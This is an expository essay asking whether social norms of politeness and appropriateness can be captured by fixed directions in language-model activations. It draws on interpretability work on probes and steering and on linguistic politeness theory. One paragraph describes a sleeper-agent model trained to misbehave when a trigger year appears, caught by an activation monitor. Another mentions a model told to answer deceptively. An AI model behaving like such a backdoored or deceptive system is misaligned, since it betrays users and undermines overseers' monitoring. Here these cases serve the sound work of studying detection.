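# Can context-dependent social norms be captured by fixed internal directions in language models?

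## Activations, directions and the two ways of using them

Social norms govern which wording suits which occasion. "Send me the file by five" is an ordinary message to a friend but a brusque one to a senior client. A version with a title, an apology for the short notice and an indirect question would suit the client, but the friend might take it for sarcasm. The same form, or wording, can therefore differ in appropriateness, which is how well an act or utterance fits the norms that hold for its speaker, listener, relationship, situation and culture.

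Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, encounter context-dependent social norms whenever they draft or judge a message. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these models, often describes what a model represents as a set of fixed directions in its internal activations, such as one that separates positive from negative sentiment and another that separates true from false statements. Can one such direction encode a norm when what counts as appropriate changes with the context? This question has two parts, which discussions often merge even though answering one doesn't settle the other. The first is whether an observer can use a fixed direction to read from the activations that a message suits its listener. The second is whether adding a fixed vector to the activations makes the model write messages that suit their listeners.

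### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they turn text into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary, so that "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table learned in training then turns that number into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand. At this stage, "cat" has the same vector in every text, apart from a term for its position.

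The layers then bring in the context. Each layer contains an attention module, which copies information from other positions in the text into the current one, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms each position separately and nonlinearly. Both add their result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

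h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is what the layer receives, h′_ℓ is the same thing after attention has added its part, and h_ℓ is the activation that goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, a final linear map and a normalising step turn the activation into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer, computed from that token and all the text before it. Older word vectors gave each word one list of numbers for all its uses. Braun collects cases where this misleads, such as "bad" in "not too bad actually" and "Gift", which means a present in English and poison in German. A transformer gives such words different activations in different contexts. But in a model that runs from left to right, an activation can't draw on later text. In another of Braun's examples, "He called me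 an idiot, but he was just joking", the activation of "idiot" can't take into account the later statement that he was joking, but the activations of tokens after that statement can. This is one reason researchers often take their measurements at the last token of a text.

The request "send me the file by five" also produces different activations after "Dear Dr Okafor" than after "hey mate". A fixed direction can therefore give different results in different contexts, because the activation changes. This means that a norm's variation with context does not rule out its lying along a fixed direction. The harder question is whether the model's layers have already combined listener, relationship and wording into something that a single direction can pick up.

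### Reading along a direction, and adding one

A direction is a fixed vector w in the space of activations. To project an activation h onto it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products, which gives a single number, w·h. A linear probe is a classifier that works on this number. It computes

w·h + b

and predicts that the property is present when the result is above zero. Researchers find w and the offset b by fitting them to labelled examples.

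There is a simpler way to get a direction. Take the average activation on examples that have the property, and subtract the average on examples that lack it. The result is a difference-of-means vector, which Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, describe as the most widely used recipe for a steering vector. A steering vector v is a fixed vector that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its output:

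h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The model's weights stay as they were; the later layers simply carry on from the altered activation.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations have only two entries and that messages differ only in formality and urgency. The model represents formality by the vector (1, 0) and urgency by (1, 1), and adds the vectors for whichever of these properties a message has.

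| Message | Activation h | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, not urgent | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Formal, not urgent | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Informal, urgent | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Formal, urgent | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The two formal messages average (1.5, 0.5) and the two informal ones (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-of-means vector for formality is (1, 0). It works as a steering vector, since adding it to the informal urgent message (1, 1) gives exactly the formal urgent one, (2, 1). It fails as a reading direction because the calm formal message and the urgent informal one both project to 1. The direction w = (1, −1) with b = −0.5 reads formality regardless of urgency, giving +0.5 for both formal messages and −0.5 for both informal ones. But adding w to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), a message with twice the usual formality and no urgency.

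Even where everything is linear, the best vector to read with and the best vector to add can differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates why with the features "cat" and "happy". The vectors that represent them need not be at right angles for probes to recover both perfectly, as long as each probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector. Nguyen and Leng (2025) note in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that in one application to truthfulness, vectors from probes steered a model significantly worse than vectors from activation differences.

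A careless choice of data can mix other features into the vector. If every formal example had been calm and every informal one urgent, the difference of means would have been (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1), a vector that both raises formality and removes urgency. The calculation alone would not have revealed this. A vector that a researcher labels "politeness" may likewise contain any other feature that separated the polite examples from the rude ones.

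Reading and adding also depend on context differently. The activations for the friend's message and the client's message already reflect their contexts, so projecting them onto the same w can give different readings. Adding αv shifts both activations by the same vector, so any difference in the effect must come from the activations before the addition and from how the later layers process the sum.

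### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Its modest form applies to some concepts, and its strong form to all or nearly all of them. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Those early results were uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors gave the right answer to 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

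Sentiment provided early evidence that language models can represent a concept as a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) followed up on a finding from before the transformer, a single "sentiment neuron" whose value tracked the mood of a text. The abstract of the version titled *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports one direction that mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks, with positive at one end and negative at the other. When the researchers removed that direction, the models lost 76% of their above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at the commas accounted for 36%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so this shows that an activation can hold a summary of earlier text.

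The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis has not held up. Lee and colleagues list features that researchers found in other shapes: the days of the week on a circle, the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral, and token positions in a recurrent network on concentric shells. The circles, from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), are the best-known counterexample, but researchers still dispute how much they prove. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs features that were originally one-dimensional and linear. It adds that the field has not agreed on how to state the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

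The modest form has the opposite weakness, since hardly anything could refute it. If a concept turns out to have no direction, a defender can always reply that the claim covered only some concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who makes such a claim should specify in advance the model, the place in the model, the feature, and the test data. They retell a case that shows how much the choice of feature can matter, in which a small model learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The first probes did worse because of the labels the researchers had chosen. Something similar could happen with social norms, where a probe for "polite" might do badly even if the model has a direction for "too familiar for this listener".

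*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns to sentiment with a design close to the case of the friend and the client. GPT-4o wrote up 221 neutral events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children, peers), 3,536 texts in all. For each matched pair, the researchers subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one in a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model, all with seven or eight billion parameters.

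On events not used to find the direction, the average difference for a tone or an audience pointed almost exactly the same way as the direction, with a median cosine between 0.953 and 0.975 (1 would be a perfect match). So there is a common sentiment direction that holds across tones and readers. In individual pairs, however, it accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The averages match the direction more closely because averaging cancels whatever the pairs do not share. The remainder still carried information about the context. After removing the common direction, Du and colleagues could recover the tone and the audience of unseen texts more often than with shuffled labels, by a wide margin for tone in most set-ups but by as little as five percentage points for audience in one. A direction can therefore be real and stable across contexts and still miss most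 of what the context does. The texts are synthetic and the models small, so the exact shares may not carry over to other material.

An activation also has a length, and its projection onto a direction depends on both that length and its angle to the direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of length and angle in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data about truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For each concept, they trained one probe on the raw activations, one on activations scaled to length one, and one on the length alone. The first two did about equally well, and the third stayed near chance. For these concepts, at least, the information is almost entirely in the activation's direction rather than its length.

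Steering with h′ = h + αv changes both the direction and the length of an activation, by amounts that depend on its original length. Suppose the added vector has length 3 and is at right angles to the activation. If the activation has length 4, adding the vector turns it by about 37 degrees and lengthens it by a quarter. If it has length 12, it turns by only 14 degrees and its length barely changes. The same α can therefore affect one token much more strongly than another. Length also affects fluency. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations far towards a concept, letting them lengthen by a fifth improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model still predicts ordinary text, by a factor of roughly 1.8. It changed the effect on the concept by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They intervened at a single layer in each model, and none of their concepts was a social norm.

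### Decoding is not use

Even if a probe separates appropriate from inappropriate messages with 95% accuracy, the model may not judge appropriateness along that direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (a linear map can recover the property from the activation) from its use (the model's output depends on it). A probe tests only formation. Researchers build it outside the model and fit it to whatever in the activation correlates with the labels, and the later layers may not use that information. The probe may also have found a property other than the intended one. If the appropriate messages in the data contain more titles and more instances of "please", a probe for appropriateness can score well by detecting polite forms.

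Several experiments show a gap between what probes can read from activations and what interventions can change. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but the effect of intervening was concentrated around the fifth. Probe accuracy alone therefore didn't show where to intervene. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a linear map that recovered a truth value without error, yet adding small amounts of the corresponding direction had no effect in two tests, though larger amounts might have. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens' activations between images changed the answer, although probes found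 little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but swapping their activations no longer changed the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is told to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few features. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting 16 features that were high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features high only on the probe's list and 1%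 for 16 random features. The model still gave well-formed answers, so the flips were not due to general breakdown. On data not used for the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, with random features still at 1%. Some of the features the probe reads do affect the model's answers, but the probe's weights do not show which ones.

To guard against a probe that merely memorises, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. Barez and colleagues define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A second control is to compare the direction with random ones, which can perform better than expected in a space of thousands of dimensions. A third is to test on held-out data, and the way the data is split matters. Du and colleagues split theirs by event, so that the same restaurant booking did not appear in both halves in different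 wording. A test of social norms would need to keep all examples of a given relationship or situation on the same side of the split.

None of these reaches the question of use. For that, one has to change the activation and watch the behaviour. In amnesic probing, researchers delete the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether the model gets worse at the task. In the two-entry example, with w = (1, −1), the formal urgent message (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5). Its formality is gone, as intended, but its urgency has gone up by half, so a change in the output could come from either. A null result is ambiguous as well, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else. Activation patching does the reverse: it takes the component along w from one input and puts it into another, to see whether the output follows.

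Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that its makers had trained to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A difference-of-means direction, computed from a handful of questions and answers unrelated to the trigger, separated the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. A monitor built on such a direction is useful whether or not the model uses the direction in its own computation. Similarly, a monitor that flags rude drafts to clients would only need to decode rudeness from the activations.

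The case that a model uses a direction is stronger when both reading and adding it succeed against controls, and Du and colleagues come near to that for tone. They added tone vectors to a Llama model as it wrote. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone 92.8% of the time, against alternatives that included sentences steered with a random direction or towards the wrong tone. Good news stayed good and bad news stayed bad in 150 of 152 outputs. The formal–casual direction also correctly ordered 18 of 20 pairs of sentences by a human writer, compared with about 10 for random directions. This is good evidence for a direction that can be used both to measure and to change how formal the wording is. However, it measures only how formal a sentence like "Would you be so kind as to send the file?" is, and the right amount of formality differs between the friend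 and the client.

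## Politeness theory and what makes an utterance appropriate

Most later linguistic work on how much formality suits a friend or a client builds on or disputes Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), whose core first appeared in 1978. They studied three unrelated languages in detail (Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and English in England and the United States) and found that speakers of all three soften their words in remarkably similar ways. They concluded that one set of principles underlies the variety, and they built a model of those principles.

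### Face, threats and the formula

Brown and Levinson's model starts from face, or a person's public self-image, a concept that the sociologist Erving Goffman had introduced to the study of conversation. They split it into positive face, the wish to be approved of, and negative face, the wish to be left unimpeded. Everyone has both wants and knows that other people do too.

Many ordinary acts conflict with one of these wants, and Brown and Levinson call them face-threatening acts. Requests and orders threaten the listener's negative face, while criticism and disagreement threaten the listener's positive face. Speakers can also threaten their own face, since they admit a fault when they apologise and a debt when they accept a favour. Brown and Levinson also include offers and compliments, because an offer obliges the listener to accept or refuse, and a compliment on someone's coat may hint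 that the speaker would like to have it.

A speaker who is about to threaten someone's face has five options, which Brown and Levinson rank from the riskiest to the safest. Someone who needs a lift to the station could do any of the following:

1. Ask baldly: "Drive me to the station."
2. Use positive politeness, which appeals to closeness or approval: "You're a star, you always rescue me. Run me to the station?"
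3. Use negative politeness, which plays down the imposition and leaves room to refuse: "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly drive me to the station?"
4. Go off record, with a hint that the listener is free to ignore: "My train leaves in twenty minutes and there's no bus."
5. Say nothing, and call a taxi.

The choice depends on how serious the threat is, which Brown and Levinson express as a sum:

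W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the act is considered in that culture. W is the weight of the threat. The greater W is, the further down the list the speaker should go.

Suppose that each factor runs from 1 to 5, and that speakers ask baldly when W is 3 or 4, use positive politeness at 5 or 6, use negative politeness from 7 to 10, drop a hint at 11, and keep quiet from 12 upwards. These scores and cut-offs are only for illustration. The small request is to borrow a pen (R = 1), and the large one is for an hour's help carrying boxes up to a third-floor flat (R = 5).

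| Listener | D | P | W for the pen | W for the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 1 | 1 | 3: "Give me your pen." | 7: "I'm sorry to ask, but could you possibly spare an hour for these boxes?" |
| Stranger | 5 | 1 | 7: "I'm sorry to bother you, but could I possibly borrow your pen?" | 11: "I'll never get these upstairs by myself." |
| Employer | 3 | 4 | 8: "Would you mind if I borrowed your pen for a moment?" | 12: says nothing |

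Asking a friend for an hour and asking a stranger for a pen both come to 7, so the model predicts similar wording for both, which sounds about right for English. The sum also has no interactions, meaning that the effect of one factor never depends on the value of another. For example, replacing the friend with the employer adds 5 to the weight of a request for either an hour or a pen. Whether people's judgements really add up like this has to be measured.

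In the formula, everything about the context, including the listener, the relationship and the culture, matters only through its effect on a single number, W. Of the theories, politeness theory is therefore the most favourable to the idea that one direction could encode a norm. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so if a model's activations held D, P and R along three separate directions, a probe could read W along a fourth. The formula can also accommodate cultural variation, since a society that thinks borrowing money is shameful would give that request a higher R and W would be calculated the same way.

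W measures how much softening the occasion calls for, and a message is appropriate if it contains about that much. If F is the softening in the wording, measured on the same scale, then F − W is negative for a brusque message and positive for an over-elaborate one. A linear probe could compute this difference too. But appropriate messages lie around zero, and a probe with one threshold only divides the scale in two. It could detect "too familiar" or "too elaborate", but it couldn't separate "just right" from both.

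The formula also leaves out how speakers arrive at the three values. Brown and Levinson did not treat these as fixed properties of people. A bank manager has power over a junior employee, but the employee has power over the manager when serving on the jury at the manager's trial. A speaker therefore has to understand the situation before there are any values to add. A listener, in turn, can't recover the separate values from the total. If a colleague who normally says "got a pen?" asks one morning whether you would mind terribly if she borrowed yours, she may be feeling distant or deferential, or she may think the pen is expensive. Brown and Levinson regarded this ambiguity as evidence that speakers do combine the factors.

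### Politeness in the wording and politeness in the situation

The linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed a different scheme in 1983, with six maxims: tact, generosity, approbation (praise of others), modesty, agreement and sympathy. *Politeness: West and East* (Leech and Larina, 2014) combines them into one "Grand Strategy of Politeness". To be polite, a speaker expresses meanings that place a high value on what belongs to the other person or a low value on what belongs to the speaker.

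Leech's theory resembles Brown and Levinson's, but it treats politeness as more than a way to make up for threats to face. In Brown and Levinson's model, even a friendly remark mostly serves that purpose. For Leech, a compliment or an invitation can simply give the listener something, and then directness can be the polite choice. A host who tells a guest "You must come and stay with us next time" and refuses to hear "no" is being kind by pressing the guest to accept. Leech and Larina describe Russian hosts as especially insistent. An English invitation that adds "please don't worry if you have other plans" can strike a Russian as insincere, or even offensive.

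In the formula, a low R for invitations would explain why a Russian host doesn't need to soften one, but not why softening gives offence. Brown and Levinson argue that speakers who soften too much imply that the threat is greater than the listener supposed, perhaps because they see more distance between the two of them. The Russian guest may therefore hear the escape clause as cold. This accounts well for plain invitations but less well for insistent ones, because an insistent host adds pressure on purpose, and that pressure makes an invitation more appropriate even though it would make a request less so.

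Leech also distinguished two scales of politeness, a distinction that bears more directly on what a probe might be measuring. On the absolute scale, people can rank wordings without any context. "Could you possibly help me?" is more polite than "Can you help me?", which is more polite than "Help me". The relative scale measures politeness against the norms of a society, group or situation, and on this scale a speaker can be too polite or not polite enough. Leech and Larina's example is "Could I possibly interrupt?", which ranks high on the absolute scale but may sound coldly sarcastic when someone says it to relatives who are hogging the conversation.

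Du and colleagues' formal–casual direction, which ordered sentences by their wording, looks like a candidate for the absolute scale. A direction for the relative scale would have to score the same sentence differently in a committee meeting and at the family dinner table. Even the absolute scale is specific to a language. English requests have unusually many degrees of indirectness, up to "I wonder if you'd mind just standing over there for a second?", and Leech and Larina say Russian has no sentences of this last kind. A Russian imperative with *pozhaluysta* ("please") and the polite verb form is courteous enough for a stranger.

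### Objections from Japanese and Chinese

The Japanese linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto made a more basic objection, that much of politeness has nothing to do with threats to face. Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, questioned whether the two kinds of face apply to Japanese at all. In one example, a Japanese speaker can end the sentence "today is Saturday" with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, in rising order of formality. The speaker has to choose one according to who is listening, even though the statement threatens nobody's face. Matsumoto concluded that honorifics, the forms that mark respect or social position, show where the speaker stands in relation to others. On this view, the wish to keep one's own territory free from interference is foreign to Japanese culture.

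Ide calls the underlying principle *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment". It means choosing the forms that social convention prescribes for the roles and the setting. Its counterpart is volition, in which speakers choose strategies such as joking or seeking agreement to get a message across well. *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* (Pizziconi, 2003), a critical review of both linguists' work, quotes an earlier paper by Ide and four colleagues in which speakers guided by discernment "submit passively to the requirements of the system". Ide and her colleagues considered both principles to be at work in every language, with discernment more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English.

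Usami and Fukada defended the formula, replying that it already covers honorifics because a superior's greater power raises P, and therefore W, whatever the sentence is about. But as Pizziconi points out, this does not explain why a remark about the day of the week should count as a threat, or what the honorific is supposed to soften.

Pizziconi's own defence of Brown and Levinson works better on another of Matsumoto's examples, *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, a greeting used in introductions that literally means something like "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto took it for a request, and therefore an imposition, that nevertheless conveys deference, which Brown and Levinson's account of deference would not allow. Pizziconi points out that the greeting contains a humble verb form that speakers otherwise use for acts that benefit the listener. A student can use this form to offer to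 write down the class's e-mail addresses for a teacher, but it sounds odd in "Shall I write an essay for you?" The word *doozo* also changes how the greeting should be read, since replacing *sumimasen* ("excuse me") with *doozo* turns "open the window" from a request into an invitation to open it if you like. So the speaker is honouring the listener as someone with favours to grant, which is positive politeness. Pizziconi also cites evidence that Japanese speakers respect one another's territory, for instance by turning a blunt assertion about the listener into a tentative negative question.

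That is enough to reject the claim that negative face is alien to Japanese. It doesn't explain the Saturday example, though, and Pizziconi grants that Brown and Levinson's model leaves out honorifics used when there is no threat to face. The distinction between discernment and volition is also blurred. Ide's own 1982 work described speakers who used or avoided honorifics to show distance or intimacy, so they were not just passively submitting to norms.

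The dispute over motives matters less than it might seem to whether one number is enough. If the ending of "today is Saturday" depends on distance and rank, then D + P still predicts it, whether or not anyone's face is at stake. A bigger difficulty is that Japanese honorifics depend on more than one person. The verb ending depends on the listener, while the choice of verb can depend on the person the sentence is about. A student telling a friend that the professor has arrived can combine a respectful verb with a casual ending (*sensei ga irasshatta*). The same student telling the professor that her own brother is coming would combine a humble verb with a formal ending (*ani ga mairimasu*). No single level of politeness produces both sentences, so a model that gets them right needs at least two values.

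Writing about modern Chinese, Yueguo Gu (1990) disputed what counts as a threat to face. Gu argued that an invitation does not normally threaten a Chinese listener's negative face, even when the host keeps insisting after the guest has declined several times. Gu also stressed that politeness has a moral side, because society expects people to lower themselves and elevate others, and disapproves when they don't. Haugh (2005) notes that most of the critical studies of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and other languages similarly charge that Brown and Levinson's concern with autonomy is Anglo-American.

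A defender of Brown and Levinson could answer that their theory predicts the guest's refusals. If accepting dinner creates a debt, a guest protects face by not accepting too quickly. Leech and Larina treat "individualist" and "group-centred" as positions on a scale, rather than as an absolute divide between East and West. They quote Brown and Levinson's statement that the application of the principles "differs systematically across cultures", and within them. They add that if different societies had no pattern in common, it would make no sense to use the word "politeness" for all of them.

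This defence has a drawback. Pizziconi, too, locates the cultural differences in what people count as a loss or gain of face, which is the value of R in the formula. But if R is low for an insistent host in Beijing and high for one in London simply because people in the two cities react differently, the formula is still a sum, but all the cultural knowledge is in R, which only restates the local norm.

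### Is any wording polite in itself?

Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, go further than critics who want to add to Brown and Levinson's theory. They argue that the theory describes how people soften threats to face, which is not the same as politeness. In their view, most talk is what the situation calls for and goes unnoticed. They therefore divide behaviour into four categories: impolite, appropriate and unremarkable, appropriate and noticeably polite, and over-polite. The first and last are inappropriate, so appropriateness lies in the middle, as it does on Leech's relative scale.

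Locher and Watts conclude that no wording is inherently polite. How a request for a pen comes across depends heavily on the people involved. Between husband and wife, "Lend me your pen" and "Could you lend me your pen?" may be equally acceptable, with neither wording more polite than the other. "Oi! Pen!" sounds rude on the page but can be good-humoured banter, and a request that begins "I wonder whether you would be so very kind" will often sound ironic.

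In one of Locher and Watts's recordings, from 1985, a woman wants her husband to consider emigrating to Australia but won't say so openly. He is a year from retirement and expects a very small pension. When he talks of earning a living in Britain, she tells him that his ideas don't seem feasible and asks what he is being optimistic about. One of the silences between them lasts seven and a half seconds. Neither softens anything, and the other two people present don't step in. Locher and Watts argue that the bluntness is appropriate because this is how the family quarrels.

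At a dinner party in Philadelphia, the guests praised the cook, who protested that it was "just a bird" and then thanked them. The guests practically had to say something of this kind. Earlier in the evening, one of them had told the hosts' teenage daughter, at length, that she was more beautiful every time they met. Nobody would have noticed if that compliment had gone unsaid, so it can be heard as polite in a way that the praise for the cook cannot.

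These readings are plausible but hard to check. Watts was a member of the first family and Locher was a guest at the dinner. They chose not to ask the others what they had thought, because such questions force people to use a scale from polite to impolite that may not have been on their minds at the time. That is a fair worry about questionnaires, but it leaves the analysts' own judgment as the main evidence.

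In *Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions* (Brown, 1995), a study of a conventional form of irony in Tzeltal, Brown had already argued that politeness lies in conveying a polite intention and does not inhere in linguistic form. Brown therefore agrees with Locher and Watts that wording alone doesn't make a sentence polite. For Brown, politeness depends on the intention that the listener attributes to the speaker, whereas for Locher and Watts it depends on the participants' judgement, which can vary between people in the same situation.

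Locher and Watts (2008), in *Relational work and impoliteness*, found a disagreement on an American food forum about whether a waiter had been rude. A customer in an almost empty restaurant had a dirty fork and took a clean one from the next table. The waiter saw this, fetched another fork and marched across the room to replace the missing one. In the 25 comments, some people saw nothing wrong, some thought it depended on how he had marched, and others blamed the customer for taking the fork.

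Some of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about the facts, since nobody on the forum could see the waiter's face. But the people who blamed the customer were disagreeing about what customers are entitled to do, and more facts might not have changed their minds. This makes it hard to train a probe on such examples, because a majority label would train the probe to predict what most commenters think and discard the information that a waiter and a diner may judge the same act by different standards.

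### Excess, insult and rebuke

Each of these theories can account for excessive politeness between friends. Brown and Levinson can say that the elaborate request for a pen implies a distance or a difference in power that the friend had not known about. On Leech's relative scale the request is too polite, and on Ide's account it breaks the convention for talking to someone close. Locher and Watts hypothesize that listeners react to it much as they would to rudeness. They also observe that some English speakers would dislike the request but still call it "polite". Politeness ratings may therefore reflect the wording of an utterance and not whether it was appropriate.

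Mock insults are harder for these theories to explain. Suppose someone greets an old friend who has arrived late with "Here he is, the useless idiot." The formula explains why the speaker needn't soften the remark, since W is very low, but not why the insult is warmer than a plain "hello". Brown and Levinson count joking as a form of positive politeness, and Leech proposed a separate banter principle, under which an obviously untrue and impolite remark can signal solidarity. Both explanations rely on the listener knowing that the speaker doesn't mean it. Ide's discernment explains the plain forms that friends use with each other better than it explains mock insults. Locher and Watts can call the greeting appropriate, but their approach rules out very little in advance.

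The mock insult is also a problem for the single number. Saying "useless idiot" to a stranger increases hostility, while saying it to the friend increases warmth. Because the effect of the words changes sign with the relationship, the two interact, and adding a score for the words to a score for the relationship cannot reproduce the result. The effect can also change within the friendship, since the joke may not be safe if the friend has just lost his job.

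A polite form can also serve as a rebuke. Suppose a manager asks an employee who is looking at his phone, "Would you mind terribly joining us?" The wording suits a large favour from a distant acquaintance. Both people know that neither description fits, so the employee looks for another reason for the excess politeness and finds criticism. Brown's account relies on this kind of inference about intentions, which explains how the question can insult him without a single rude word. The question is over-polite on Leech's relative scale, but it would also be over-polite from a nervous new manager who had misjudged the tone. F − W could be identical in the two cases, so an observer has to know something about the speaker to tell the reprimand from the slip. Locher and Watts would look at how the employee takes the question, although he could misread the nervous manager too.

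### Appropriateness as local convention

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024), mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, begins with what communities do, whereas Brown and Levinson begin with what individuals want. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction as any utterance or act that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. On this account, people address a client by her title because others have generally done so and those who didn't have met with disapproval. The norm need not protect anybody's face, and it may be arbitrary and can change.

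These definitions describe dealings with strangers. Leibo and colleagues argue that among friends and family, appropriateness also depends on the history of the particular people. For example, friends may take turns to pay for dinner, so whether one of them can say "your turn" depends on who paid last time. The distance between them, their relative power and the cost of the meal could be the same every week, so D + P + R would be the same too, even though the remark is appropriate in some weeks and not in others. One could adjust R for who paid last, but that would again put the context into the term that was supposed to summarise it.

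Leibo and colleagues object to a single universal standard for two reasons. The first is that the same person applies different standards in different places. An assistant that helps to write fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten, and a comedy writer and a customer with a complaint need different kinds of help. The second is political. They argue that societies hold together because they have ways to settle conflicts, even though their members have different objectives. Aligning everyone, or every AI system, with one set of values may then amount to one group imposing its values on the rest.

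A universalist can correctly point out that Leibo and colleagues also propose a universal, since on their account appropriateness helps people live together wherever it occurs. But we can infer little about the content of rules from a shared function, since driving on the left and driving on the right serve the same purpose. The theory also doesn't imply that whatever a community finds appropriate is good, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. Their account is a theoretical proposal, and they write that a theory "can only be judged by its usefulness".

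A single direction could exist even without a universal standard, because a model's earlier layers could apply the local norms and the direction could represent only the verdict that an utterance doesn't fit its context. To look for such a direction, a researcher would need examples judged by members of each community. Written rules would cover only some of the norms, because many are what Leibo and colleagues call implicit. For example, people agree that someone is standing too close in a conversation, although none of them could state the correct distance.

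## How far norms vary between situations and societies

People can't put many of their norms into words, so researchers have to infer them from how people phrase things and how they judge others' conduct. In the 1980s, the linguists Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper led a project that compared how speakers of different languages phrase requests and apologies. Participants read short scenes with a line of dialogue missing and wrote what they would say, so speakers of every language had to ask for the same favours.

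### Requests, apologies and the word "polite"

Indiana University's *Requests*, an online introduction to the subject, lists seven countries covered by the project's 1989 volume: the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel. The researchers sorted requests by how much the listener has to work out. "Lend me your notes" is direct, "Could you lend me your notes?" is indirect in a conventional way, and "I missed yesterday's lecture" is a hint.

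Australians made the least direct requests in an early comparison with speakers of American English, Hebrew, Canadian French and Argentinian Spanish. According to CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a summary by a language centre at the University of Minnesota, about 90% of their requests were conventionally indirect or hints, and most used a stock formula such as "could you" or "would you mind". CARLA adds that this does not make Australians more polite. If nearly everyone says "could you" for nearly every favour, the phrase shows no special consideration, and people may notice its absence instead. Apologies differed less, with no significant differences in style between speakers of Hebrew, French and Australian English. These findings are based on what people wrote that they would say, which may be tidier than what they do say.

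Later comparisons bear more directly on Brown and Levinson's formula, which adds distance, power and the size of the imposition (R) to give the weight of a threat to face. *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish* found that people in both Spain and Uruguay made requests more indirectly the less they knew the listener, as the formula predicts, but the Uruguayans sounded more tentative because they added more softening words and phrases. Ogiermann (2009) compared apologies in English, Polish and Russian and concluded that apologising seems to threaten face less for Russian speakers than for the other two groups. The formula can account for this with a lower value of R.

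Differences between societies in how much each factor counts are harder for a fixed direction to capture. *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail requests of Korean and American corporate employees* found that power mattered more than familiarity in how Korean employees worded requests, and that this was less true of the Americans. In the earlier example of the pen and the boxes, replacing a friend with an employer added 5 to the weight of a request, 3 of it for power. In a society where power counts double, the same change would add 8. Each society's rule would still be a sum, but no single set of fixed coefficients would fit both, because the effect of power depends on the society. A model would have to scale power for each society before one direction could represent the weight of a request in both.

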